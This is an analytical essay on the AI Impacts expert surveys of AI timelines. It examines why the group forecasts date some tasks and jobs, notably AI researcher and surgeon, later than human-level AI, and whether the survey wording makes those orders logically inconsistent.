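# When AI researchers date single tasks and jobs later than human-level AI

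## The survey questions and the rule that links their answers

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), researchers who publish at leading AI venues estimate when machines will reach various milestones. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has run the survey repeatedly since 2016. Most of the milestones cover a single task, such as folding laundry, or a single occupation, such as truck driving, but two are general. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

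The dates for the narrow milestones do not always fit the dates for the general ones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) combines the answers to the 2023 edition into a group forecast that gives HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047. The forecast puts the even chance of automating the job of AI researcher later than that. Jeffrey Heninger points out in *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* that this date is also later than the one for any single task in the survey.

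These two forecasts are an odd pair. AI researchers read papers, write code, run experiments and decide what to try next. Machines that beat people at every task would beat them at these, so machines should be able to do the job of AI researcher by the time HLMI arrives, and quite possibly well before. A respondent might still defend the order by arguing that a job is more than its tasks, or by interpreting the two questions in different ways. Whether such a defence works depends on the exact wording of the questions, and it is needed only if the same people gave both dates.

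### Who answers

AI Impacts counts 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. For the first two editions it invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, wrote to every author whose address it could find, and offered $50 for taking part. About 15% of the people it reached responded. The broader recruitment should have little effect on comparisons over time, since the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held much the same opinions as the whole sample. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the organisers have reused the questions almost unchanged, apart from additions and small updates to the task descriptions.

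The respondents are experts on AI, not on forecasting, and few have worked out dates before they take the survey. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents reported having thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. In the questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts estimated a median time of around 15 minutes for the whole survey, which also covers risks, the causes of progress and other topics, so most of the dates are presumably quick guesses.

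### The wording of the milestones

By the survey's definition, HLMI arrives once machines, working without human help, can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as acceptance as a jury member. They should also "think feasibility, not adoption", giving the date when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Just before giving their dates, respondents are told to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption".

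The survey calls an occupation "fully automatable" once unaided machines can do it "better and more cheaply than human workers", and repeats the two instructions about juries and adoption. FAOL arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable". The survey adds that, whatever the occupation, machines "could be built" that do its work better than people and at lower cost. The definition of FAOL omits the condition about scientific activity.

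Before respondents date FAOL, they date four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become fully automatable, and date that too. They therefore have five particular jobs fresh in mind when they date FAOL.

A single task counts as "feasible" once one of the richest labs could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. Taken literally, this is in one respect the most lenient of the three standards, because a task can be feasible months before any machine does it. It also has no general requirement that the machine be cheaper than a person.

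The 2023 edition had 39 such tasks, 32 of them carried over from 2022. They vary enormously in difficulty:

- folding laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing store
- assembling any LEGO set from the pieces and the instructions
- providing telephone banking services as well as human operators, without annoying customers more
- matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates
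- building a payment processing site from scratch
- installing the electrical wiring in a new home
- writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, research included
- routinely proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and coming up with the theorems as well
- solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem

### From three answers to a 50% year

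For each milestone in the survey, a respondent gives three pairs of a date and a probability, which AI Impacts collects in two ways. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, the respondent sees the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and, for each, fills in the number of years until the milestone becomes that likely. Under the fixed-years framing, the respondent sees three horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and fills in the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each.

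A researcher given the first framing might answer 5, 20 and 60 years for HLMI. The middle number gives that researcher's 50% year, the year by which they see an even chance of HLMI. A researcher given the second framing might answer 10%, 40% and 70%. Their 50% year lies after the 20-year mark, and finding it requires a curve through the three points. Grace and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and find the year at which the average crosses 50%. In the 2023 survey, the average crossed 50% at 24 years for HLMI, or 2047, and at 93 years for FAOL, or 2116. Both dates come from the averaged curve, and possibly no individual researcher gave either one.

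The framing affects the answers a good deal. In 2023, participants who filled in probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those who filled in years put it 17 years away. AI Impacts randomly assigns each participant one framing for the whole survey, so no one's answers can conflict merely because the framing changed between questions.

The questions still have one small flaw, because the last of the three fixed horizons is 40 years for HLMI but 50 years for tasks and occupations. The mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier edition, and the organisers kept it for consistency. Someone who enters the same three percentages for HLMI and for a single task will therefore appear to expect the task to reach the highest percentage ten years after HLMI, without meaning to.

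### The rule for implied events

An elementary fact about probability makes some orders of dates impossible. Let A be a general milestone and B a particular achievement, and suppose A cannot happen without B. Then in every possible future where A has happened by 2045, B has happened by 2045 too. There may also be futures where B has happened and A has not. So B is at least as likely as A to happen by 2045, and the same holds for any other date. When A's probability reaches 50%, B's must be at least 50%, so B's 50% year cannot be later than A's.

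The numbers in this example are invented. The second column gives one forecaster's probabilities for machines doing every task, and the last two columns give two possible forecasts for the job of AI researcher. The example assumes that "every task" includes everything an AI researcher does.

| By the year | Every task | AI researcher, consistent | AI researcher, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
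| 2045 | 50% | 60% | 35% |
| 2055 | 70% | 75% | 50% |

In the consistent forecast, the job is at least as likely as HLMI at each date, and its 50% year falls before 2045. In the reversed forecast, the job's 50% year is 2055, ten years after HLMI's. In the middle row, the forecaster gives a 50% chance that machines will do every task by 2045 but only a 35% chance that they will do one particular job by then. The forecaster must therefore give at least a 15% chance to futures in which machines do everything better than people but cannot do the work of an AI researcher, which the supposition just made rules out.

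The rule allows B to come decades before A or on the same day. It applies to whole probability curves, so comparing only the 50% years can miss violations. A forecaster might order the 50% years correctly and still give a single task a lower chance than HLMI at some early date. But a reversal at the 50% mark is enough to show a violation.

The rule applies only if two conditions hold. First, A must imply B, which depends on what words like "task" cover. Second, both probabilities must rest on the same assumptions. For example, a researcher who fears a war or a collapse in funding could consistently give an early date for HLMI, assuming that science proceeds undisturbed, and a later date for the automation of the AI researcher's job, without that assumption.

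Grace and colleagues did enforce a simpler, related rule. A milestone that has arrived by 2033 has also arrived by 2043, so the probability of arrival by 2043 cannot be lower than the probability by 2033. In 2023 they excluded 555 answers from 206 participants whose probabilities fell over time, because this is logically impossible. Their list of exclusions includes no similar check between milestones, so answers that dated a task or job later than the general milestone that implies it stayed in the data.

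### Who dated what

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to date either HLMI or FAOL, and analysed 1,714 valid answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in the preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that they chose the group sizes partly by the importance of each question and the value of having more answers to it. The four occupations were in the same block as FAOL, so only the FAOL group dated those.

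It is less clear which respondents dated individual tasks. Heninger, who worked at AI Impacts during the 2022 and 2023 editions but was not closely involved in the survey, says each respondent dated either four occupations or four of the 39 tasks before reaching the HLMI question. If no one did both, the FAOL group dated no individual tasks, so no respondent's task dates can be compared with their own FAOL dates.

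The question totals are too high for a strict split, in which each person was asked only the HLMI questions or only the FAOL questions. Under such a split, a member of the HLMI group would face five dating questions (four tasks, then HLMI) and a member of the FAOL group six (four occupations, the self-chosen last occupation, then FAOL). The 2,752 people who saw such questions in 2023 would have faced at most 16,512, but Grace and colleagues counted 17,793 before discarding invalid answers. The excess was proportionally larger in 2022, with 5,218 questions for 711 people, where a strict split allows at most 4,266.

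The number of answers per task also indicates that nearly everyone dated four tasks, whichever general milestone they were asked about. Each of the 39 tasks received around 250 estimates, for a total of nearly 10,000. At four tasks per person, that would take more than 2,400 people. The 1,714 people with valid HLMI answers could have supplied only about 175 estimates per task.

The layout of the 2022 questionnaire shows how this came about. The HLMI question and the block on occupations are both labelled "1 of 7" because they are alternatives at the same step. The single tasks are labelled "5 of 7", a later step for both groups. AI Impacts adds that the random draws at different steps are independent, except that the framing stays the same throughout. Heninger may still be right that in 2023 the tasks came before HLMI, since the organisers mention in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress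 in AI* (2023) that they changed the order and flow of some questions that year.

A reversal shows that one person contradicted themselves only if that person answered both questions. Everyone in the FAOL group gave dates for automating the AI researcher job and for FAOL within a few minutes of each other, so anyone who put the job after FAOL contradicted themselves. People in the HLMI group can also contradict themselves about tasks, but each saw only four of the 39, so only about a tenth of the group answered any particular pair, such as HLMI and the Millennium Prize problems.

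No respondent dated both HLMI and the job of AI researcher, so the reversal between 2047 and the later date for that job is a gap between two groups of people, and no individual need have given inconsistent answers. But the rule should still hold for averages. If everyone in a group thinks B is at least as likely as A by 2045, the group's average probability for B will be at least as high as its average for A. Answers from two groups drawn at random from the same population should then follow the rule too, apart from chance differences between the groups and any distortion from the fitted curves. If the gap is larger than those can explain, either many researchers would contradict themselves when given both questions, or the two sets of questions led them to think about different things.

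The question of how many years it will take until AI researcher, the respondents' own occupation, is automatable had the lowest response rate in the 2023 survey. Of the people who saw it, 90% answered, compared with an average of 96% for ordinary questions.

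## Which tasks and jobs does human-level AI really imply?

A late date for a single task breaks the rule only if HLMI cannot arrive before machines can do that task. That depends on the phrase "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every task" sets the range of things machines must do, and "than human workers" sets how well they must do them. This standard is relative, so machines need only outdo people, however well or badly people do the task.

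If an item is a task that some people already do well enough to meet the item's standard, HLMI implies it, because a machine that outdoes those people also meets the standard. If nobody can meet the standard, a machine might outdo everyone and still fail.

The definition leaves open whether machines must beat typical workers or the best ones. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, their report on the 2016 edition, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) explain that they adapted it from an earlier survey, which had asked about a machine that could do most professions at least as well as a typical human. They made this requirement more demanding. It is therefore natural to compare machines with specialists on specialised tasks. Otherwise, a machine that was better at mathematics than the average office worker could count as outperforming humans at mathematics.

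The wording of the questions also supports the implication from HLMI to single tasks. In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts asked for the probability of HLMI "existing", whereas a single task only had to be "feasible" for a leading lab within a year. If machines that can do every task already exist, each single task already meets that condition.

### Tasks that people already do

HLMI strictly implies the item about machines that "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish "today", and that think up the theorems as well. Mathematicians publish such theorems every year, so people meet the standard. The word "today" fixes that standard, even if journals become more selective once machines start submitting. Few individual mathematicians publish there routinely, but HLMI also requires machines to be cheaper than the people who do succeed, so a lab that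 wanted more theorems could run its system more.

The machine-learning paper is an even clearer case, because the respondents have written such papers themselves. The machine gets a research question in one sentence, conducts a study, and writes a paper good enough for a leading conference, with no further human input. This item lacks the word "today", so conferences could raise the bar beyond what any human author can reach. Presumably they would do so only if machines were already sending them better papers, and then machines would already have reached the milestone.

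In the wiring task, a machine must install the electrical wiring in a new home, given the same information a human would get. Electricians do this physical work for a living. HLMI includes the task unless "task" means only mental work, and nothing in the definition says so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey*, his commentary on the 2023 edition, that the definition covers all tasks, not only intellectual ones. AI Impacts also lists folding laundry and assembling LEGO among its "AI tasks".

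A few of the other tasks have conditions that HLMI does not mention. For one, respondents estimate when a machine will defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. Grace and colleagues tell respondents that DeepMind's AlphaGo probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol has probably played 50,000 in his life. A machine that plays Go better and more cheaply than any professional meets HLMI's standard for playing Go, however many games it needed to learn. One could reply that learning Go from 50,000 games is also a task people do, and I don't think the wording settles this. Either way, it would be a mistake to assume that HLMI implies all 39 tasks without reading their descriptions.

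### The Millennium Prize problems

For another item, the machine must solve one problem from a list of famous open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without human help. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Heninger reports Dávid Matolcsi's objection that nobody knew, when researchers gave their dates, whether humans could solve such problems.

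If human mathematicians would never have solved any problem on the list, human-level AI does not imply that a machine can solve one. A machine could make more progress than they would on every problem, at lower cost, and solve none of them. That would still count as doing the task "better and more cheaply than human workers", because the workers would fail at it too.

But people have solved problems of this kind. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in 2002 and 2003. The item also allows other collections of open problems, and the machine has to solve only one, so some problem on the list was probably within human reach.

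But the reply does not restore the strict implication, because it leaves out how long the work takes. Suppose the world's mathematicians would need thirty years to solve the first problem on the list, and a machine that only just qualifies as HLMI would need twenty. The machine is better than they are, but the solution still comes twenty years after HLMI. Low cost would probably shorten the wait, since a lab could run many copies at once, though some proofs may depend on a long chain of ideas that extra copies do not speed up much. A forecaster should expect a solution fairly soon after HLMI, if none has come before, but can date it somewhat later than HLMI without contradiction.

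Heninger notes that this was the only one of the 39 tasks that the 2023 group forecast placed after HLMI. So the only task in that forecast to reverse the expected order is one that HLMI does not strictly imply.

### Is an occupation a task?

Respondents who dated the four occupations saw bare labels, such as "Surgeon" and "AI researcher", under the general definition of an automatable occupation. FAOL directly implies each of them, because it arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. The explanation after the FAOL definition is slightly looser. It says that machines "could be built" to do the work, which could be read as letting FAOL arrive a little before anyone has built a robot surgeon, though the definition itself doesn't allow this.

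Whether HLMI implies that a job can be automated depends on how jobs relate to tasks. According to Heninger, Katja Grace meant "task" very broadly, so that any occupation counts as one complicated task. On that reading, HLMI covers every occupation as well as things nobody does for a living, so FAOL can come no later than HLMI. The 2017 report accordingly describes FAOL as a "logically similar question". The FAOL definition also uses the word this way, saying that for any occupation, machines could be built "to carry out the task". That sentence shows what the authors had in mind, but only the people dating FAOL saw it, so it could not guide the people dating HLMI.

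In the journal article, Grace and colleagues are more cautious. They write that because occupations might be complex tasks, consist of tasks, or be closely connected with one of these, HLMI "seems to either imply having already achieved FAOL, or suggest being close". The preprint goes further and calls the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable".

Labour researchers often treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database breaks occupations into tasks, and Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, derived more than 6,000 text-based tasks from it to measure what AI can do. Would an AI that does every task in a job better than people also do the whole job better?

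If a job is a simple chain of steps, a machine that is better than a person at every step is also better at the whole job. In an invented job with ten steps, where one failure ruins the result, a person who gets each step right 99% of the time completes the job about 90% of the time. A machine that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes it about 95% of the time. Similarly, if the machine is cheaper at every step, it is cheaper for the whole job, because the costs of the steps add up.

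If "every task" really means every task, it includes connecting the steps of a job, which is the only place where machines that do each step well could still fail at the whole. A surgeon examines a patient, decides whether to operate, operates, and follows the recovery. Something the surgeon noticed in the first conversation may matter if the patient starts bleeding during the operation, and separate machines, each excellent at its own step, might lose that information. But using what the examination revealed is part of operating well, and passing on information is also a task.

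A respondent might still understand "task" more narrowly. Heninger suggests that people may think of a task as something small and well specified, while an occupation also includes responsibilities too broad or vague to count as tasks. On this reading, machines could do every task and still make poor surgeons. AI could also do most tasks in this narrower sense and still be far from HLMI. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030, if trends persist, AI will complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success, but this is at minimally sufficient quality and leaves out physical work. A researcher with this kind of task in mind could easily give an early date for "all tasks" and a late one for whole jobs.

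The narrow reading is hard to defend because some of AI Impacts' own tasks are broad. Deciding which theorems are worth proving is a vague assignment, and so is turning one sentence into a publishable study. If these count as tasks, little in an AI researcher's job seems too vague to be one. The exception is presumably longer-range work, such as choosing a direction for several years and changing it when the results disappoint. I think the narrow reading helps explain the late date for surgeons more than the one for AI researchers, but it doesn't explain much of either.

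A different definition would avoid the problem. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Because this definition compares whole staffs, it includes any work that falls between the tasks, so nobody could date the milestone to a time when machines do all the tasks but not yet the job.

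### Mental work, and adoption

Two other readings could make a late job consistent with an early HLMI, though both go against the instructions.

One possible explanation is that respondents take "task" to mean mental work and "occupation" to include physical work as well. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility in the preprint, based on their experience testing the questions. Under this reading, a researcher could expect AI to be able to do the jobs of surgeons, truck drivers and electricians only long after HLMI. According to Heninger, it would also imply that matching the dexterity of the human hand takes more than fifty years of robotics research, even with help from very capable AI.

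Respondents may have considered only mental work when dating HLMI but included physical work when dating occupations. That could account for some of the late dates, but not for the AI researcher's, where the reversal is most striking, because that job involves little physical work. If this explanation held, the AI researcher should have come before HLMI and the surgeon after it. In the 2023 group forecast, the AI researcher came after HLMI and even after the surgeon.

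On the other reading, FAOL refers to adoption, the day when machines have actually replaced people in every occupation. The phrase "full automation of labor" does sound like an event in the economy. But AI Impacts told respondents to think of feasibility when it defined an automatable occupation. The 2022 questionnaire repeated the instruction when it asked them to name the last occupation to become automatable, so respondents who had adoption in mind missed it twice.

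Under the adoption reading, a very late FAOL is easy to defend, since one protected job is enough to delay it. Mowshowitz grants that the gap could be explained if respondents expect humans to bar AI from fully taking over at least one job that employs at least one person. As a statement about feasibility, though, he thinks the gap "makes no sense", because it leaves two generations in which AI does AI research better and more cheaply than people while the world carries on much as usual.

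Slow adoption explains later dates for some jobs better than for others. Patients and medical boards may insist on human surgeons. But an AI lab that could get better research at a lower price would have competitors who could do the same, so a long delay between feasibility and adoption would need some outside force, such as a law.

### The clause about disruption

Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that no major disruption hits science. This is the only difference that can justify dating an item later than HLMI even when HLMI strictly implies that item. It can't justify dating a job later than FAOL, because neither of those questions included the assumption.

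How much disruption would a respondent have to expect? Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 0.5 chance of arriving by 2047 if there is no disruption, and gives automated surgery a 0.4 chance of arriving by 2047 with no such assumption. Suppose also that HLMI implies the surgeon. Every future with HLMI and no disruption is then also a future with automated surgery, so:

P(surgeon) ≥ P(HLMI and no disruption) = 0.5 × P(no disruption)

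If P(surgeon) is 0.4, the chance of no disruption is at most 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The researcher must then put the probability of a major disruption before 2047 at 20% or more, which is a little under 1% a year from 2023.

That is the least the researcher must believe, because it assumes that surgery never becomes automatable if there is a disruption, and that otherwise it doesn't become automatable until all other tasks do. Surgery should be easier to automate than all tasks together. Suppose its chance is 0.6 without disruption and 0.1 with it. If p is the chance of no disruption, then 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4, so p = 0.6. The researcher now needs a 40% chance of disruption, or about 2% a year.

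The numbers become much less believable for the gap between the two general milestones. The 2023 group forecast gives FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. It gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so HLMI's chance by 2037 is somewhere in between. If we take 30% as a rough middle value, treat the group as one forecaster, and assume that HLMI implies FAOL, the chance of no disruption is at most 0.1 / 0.3, or one third. The researchers would have to think there was at least a two-thirds chance that a disaster would derail science within fourteen years of the survey.

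When asked in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, respondents gave median answers of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, according to Grace and colleagues. These answers are only a rough guide to how likely they think it is that a disruption will delay HLMI. A war or a pandemic could disrupt science without coming anywhere near extinction, and many of the AI catastrophes people fear would come after HLMI, too late to delay it. I think someone could honestly believe there is a 20% chance of major disruption by 2047, and a few respondents may well do so, but I find it much less plausible that someone would honestly put the chance at two thirds by 2037.

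It is also doubtful that many respondents reasoned this way. The clause makes a difference only if people who did not see it moved their dates later, unprompted, to allow for wars and collapses, and people who did see it left that allowance out. That is a lot to expect of people making quick guesses, and Heninger also suspects that most respondents did not read the wording so closely. The questions about single tasks lacked the clause too, so a large allowance should have put the hardest tasks later than HLMI, along with the jobs. Of the single tasks, only the Millennium item was dated later than HLMI.

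### The grades

The table ignores the disruption clause. An implication is strict if the general milestone, as worded, cannot arrive without the item. It is arguable if it depends on a word whose meaning the questions leave open, and absent if the general milestone could arrive first under every reasonable reading.

FAOL has its own column because it compares machines with people on whole occupations. A machine could do a mathematician's job better overall even if it proved weaker theorems, and an AI researcher's job need not involve conference papers. But a machine could not do an electrician's job without installing wiring, which is central to the work.

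| Item | From HLMI | From FAOL | What the HLMI grade depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routinely proving theorems for top journals | Strict | Arguable | Mathematicians already do it |
| Writing a machine-learning paper | Strict | Arguable | The respondents already do it |
| Wiring a new house | Strict | Strict | "Every task" includes physical work |
| Solving a Millennium Prize problem | Absent | Absent | Machines need only outdo people, who may fail or take decades |
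| Working as a surgeon | Arguable | Strict | Whether a job is a task or a bundle of tasks, and whether "task" includes manual work |
| Working as an AI researcher | Arguable, close to strict | Strict | Whether anything in the job is too vague to be a task |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | Arguable | Same event | Whether "task" is as broad as Grace intended |

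## What the published averages show in each edition

In every edition with published dates, the group forecast for FAOL is decades later than the one for HLMI. The table shows when each forecast reaches a 10% and a 50% chance.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Gap at 10% | 11 years | 21 years | 10 years |
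| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap at 50% | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues list these years in an appendix to their 2025 article, but two of them differ slightly elsewhere. For the 2016 FAOL forecast, the appendix has 2138 and the main text has 2136. The difference probably comes from rounding, because Grace and colleagues put FAOL 122 years away in their 2017 report but wrote 120 in its abstract, and counting from 2016 those figures give 2138 and 2136. For the 2022 HLMI forecast, AI Impacts first published 36.6 years, or 2059, and the later article has 2060. A one-year difference matters only for items very close to HLMI.

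Between 2022 and 2023, the gap between the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL shrank from 104 years to 69. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier, which AI Impacts summed up as a drop of one to five decades in the expected time to human-level performance. Both waits shortened by about a third, however, so the ratio between them did not change. In the 2022 group forecast, HLMI was 36.6 years away and FAOL was 142 years away, 3.9 times as far. In 2023 the waits were 24 and 93 years, and the ratio was again 3.9. The ratio was only 2.7 in 2016, so by this measure the answers to the two questions differed more in the later editions than in the first.

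The gap at the 10% mark is smaller, but it appears in every edition, so the two forecasts also differ about the nearer future. VentureBeat's report on the 2023 edition described as most notable the finding that the chance of machines outperforming people at every task could reach 10% within three years. Respondents who gave dates for FAOL put its 10% mark ten years later.

The 10% years have also moved differently from the 50% years. Between the 2016 and 2023 editions, HLMI's 50% year moved 14 years earlier, while its 10% year moved two years later. The wait for a 10% chance still fell from nine years to four, because the 2023 edition came seven years later.

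Grace and colleagues estimated the time to human-level performance in a third way, by asking respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, how long they had worked in it, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continues at the same rate, the median respondent's area will reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. The comparison is rough because no particular share of research areas has to reach human level before machines can do every task. Most respondents also said that progress in their area had sped up, so assuming a constant rate probably overestimates the time.

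In another question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and estimate the chance that machines will be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within thirty years of it. The median answer was 60% in both 2022 and 2023. This can be consistent with an FAOL date 69 years after HLMI. If HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and machines then have a 60% chance of becoming vastly better at all professions within thirty years, FAOL has at least a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance of arriving by 2077. The FAOL forecast passes 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, so it could well have reached 30% by 2077.

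That calculation is lenient towards the forecast because it counts only futures in which HLMI arrives by 2047 and machines become vastly better, whereas FAOL requires them only to be better. Still, these two published answers do not contradict each other.

### Dates for the specific items

For 2016, Grace and colleagues printed 50% years for the single tasks and for three of the four occupations. For the fourth, AI researcher, they printed only separate figures by where respondents had been undergraduates: 80.0 years for Europe, 109.0 for Asia and 123.6 for North America. The figure for all respondents should fall within that range, between 2096 and 2140, unless the remaining sixth of the sample gave very different answers.

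For 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues plotted each item's 50% year as a point on a chart, without printing the year. The charts give the order of the items, and the text of the article sets some limits on the dates:

- The surgeon's date was later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, when it was 2053.
- In 2023 the AI researcher came after the surgeon and before FAOL, so somewhere between 2053 and 2116.
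- All but six of the 39 tasks in 2023 had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The machine-learning paper is one of the six, and it comes before publishable theorems, which the group put 22 years away. Its date is therefore between 2033 and 2045.

The table gives the date for each task or job, or limits on that date, and compares it with the date for HLMI. Readers can calculate the exact years from the anonymised answers that AI Impacts has released.

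| Milestone | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | – |
| FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | – |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140: reversed by 35 to 79 years | After 2066: reversed by more than in 2023 | 2053 to 2116: reversed by 6 to 69 years | – |
| Surgeon | 2053: 8 years before HLMI | After 2053: probably level with HLMI or later | After 2053: reversed by at least 6 years | – |
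| Millennium Prize problem | Not in the survey | Not in the survey | After 2047: reversed, by less than the surgeon | – |
| Publishable theorems | 2059: 2 years before HLMI | Before HLMI, by more than in 2023 | 2045: 2 years before HLMI | – |
| Machine-learning paper | Not in the survey | Not in the survey | 2033 to 2045: before HLMI | – |

The last column is empty because AI Impacts gives no dates in its announcement of the 2024 results.

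### One reversal in 2016

The 2016 edition covered 36 specific items (32 tasks and four occupations), and only the job of AI researcher was dated later than HLMI. The average forecasts gave truck drivers an even chance of becoming automatable by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053, all before the 2061 date for HLMI.

The tasks were also in a plausible order. Publishable theorems came last, at 43.4 years, preceded by the Putnam mathematics competition at 33.8, a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list at 33, and Go with limited training at 17.6. HLMI, at 45 years, came after all the tasks, as consistency requires. But a consistent forecaster would probably have left a larger gap between the theorems and HLMI, since the 32 tasks are a small sample of what people do and presumably leave out some harder ones.

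The job of AI researcher is a large exception. The forecast date for an even chance of automating it was at least 35 years, and possibly almost 80 years, after the date for an even chance that machines would do every task.

The averages for the whole group hide large differences between regions. These are the waits, in years from 2016, for respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and in North America:

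| | Asia | North America |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 30 | 74 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 123.6 |
| FAOL | 104.2 | 168.6 |

In the 2016 sample, the North American group expected robot surgeons 33 years before HLMI, while the Asian group expected them very slightly after it. The Asian group gave earlier dates for both, but its date was 44 years earlier for HLMI and only ten years earlier for surgeons. Its early HLMI date therefore produced a tiny version of the surgeon reversal that appears in the whole sample in 2023.

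The Asian group dated the automation of the AI researcher's job 79 years after HLMI, and the North American group 50 years after.

The Asian group also put the AI researcher 4.8 years after FAOL. This order breaks the rule under any reading, because FAOL by definition includes every occupation. No other published average puts a job after FAOL. The group was probably only around thirty people, since 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and about 30% of the survey's respondents had been undergraduates in Asia. One or two very late answers for AI researcher could have produced a five-year difference in a forecast of more than a century.

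In the whole sample, the 50% date for AI researcher almost certainly came before the date for FAOL. FAOL reached 50% at 122 years. By then, the European and Asian groups had both passed 50% for AI researcher, and the North American group was less than two years short of it.

### Publishable theorems

No edition of the survey has published averages that support the common claim that researchers expect AI to prove publishable theorems only after it reaches human level at everything (HLMI). That expectation would be a serious mistake, because HLMI by definition includes the ability to prove such theorems.

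The date for theorems was 1.6 years before the date for HLMI in 2016 and two years before it in 2023. In 2022 the gap must have been more than two years, because the theorem date moved earlier by less than the HLMI date did between 2022 and 2023. This can be seen in Grace and colleagues' chart comparing those two editions, which is sorted by how far each date moved.

The claim may come from a loose sentence in the 2025 article, where Grace and colleagues write that respondents expect a bestselling novel by AI "20 years before" publishable theorems or the solution of a long-standing open problem. Adding 20 years to any date from 2028 onwards gives a year after HLMI's 2047. But the sentence gives a single gap for two mathematical tasks with different dates, and 20 years is too long for theorems. If theorems are 22 years away, a gap of 20 years would put the novel in 2025.

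A second possible source of reversals is a change of method within the 2017 report. When Grace and colleagues compared their results with those of another survey, they used medians and gave 2057 for HLMI, four years earlier than the group forecast of 2061. Comparing 2057 with the 2059 forecast for theorems puts theorems two years after HLMI, but the two dates come from different calculations. In the group forecasts, theorems come two years before HLMI.

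Theorems are clearly ahead of HLMI only in 2022. The two are best treated as level in 2016 and 2023, when theorems' lead is too small to mean much. Only 31 people dated the theorem task in 2016, so the 1.6-year difference could easily have gone the other way. The 2023 figure is more reliable because it rests on around 250 answers, but two years is still a narrow margin when researchers' forecasts differ by decades.

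### Why the order changed between 2022 and 2023

In the fourteen months between the two surveys, which included the release of ChatGPT, the 50% year for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. For the 32 tasks in both editions, it moved only 1.0 year earlier on average, becoming earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11.

This difference is partly arithmetic. Researchers already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those forecasts could not move thirteen years closer. But they expected AI to take decades to do surgeons' work or prove publishable theorems, so those forecasts could have moved much closer.

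Grace and colleagues tested which changes were larger than chance would explain. They used only the answers given under the fixed-probabilities framing and compared trimmed means, which leave out a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers so that a few people who answer "never" or "in ten thousand years" cannot distort the average. The table gives the change for the two general milestones, the occupations and one task. A positive number means the date came closer.

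| Milestone | Change in years, 2022 to 2023 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |
| Last occupation to become automatable | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Publishable theorems | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |

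Of the 32 tasks, the best-selling novel moved furthest, by 6.1 years, which is less than half as far as HLMI moved. An item's date can become earlier and still end up later than HLMI's if it moves less than HLMI's does, as happened with the surgeon.

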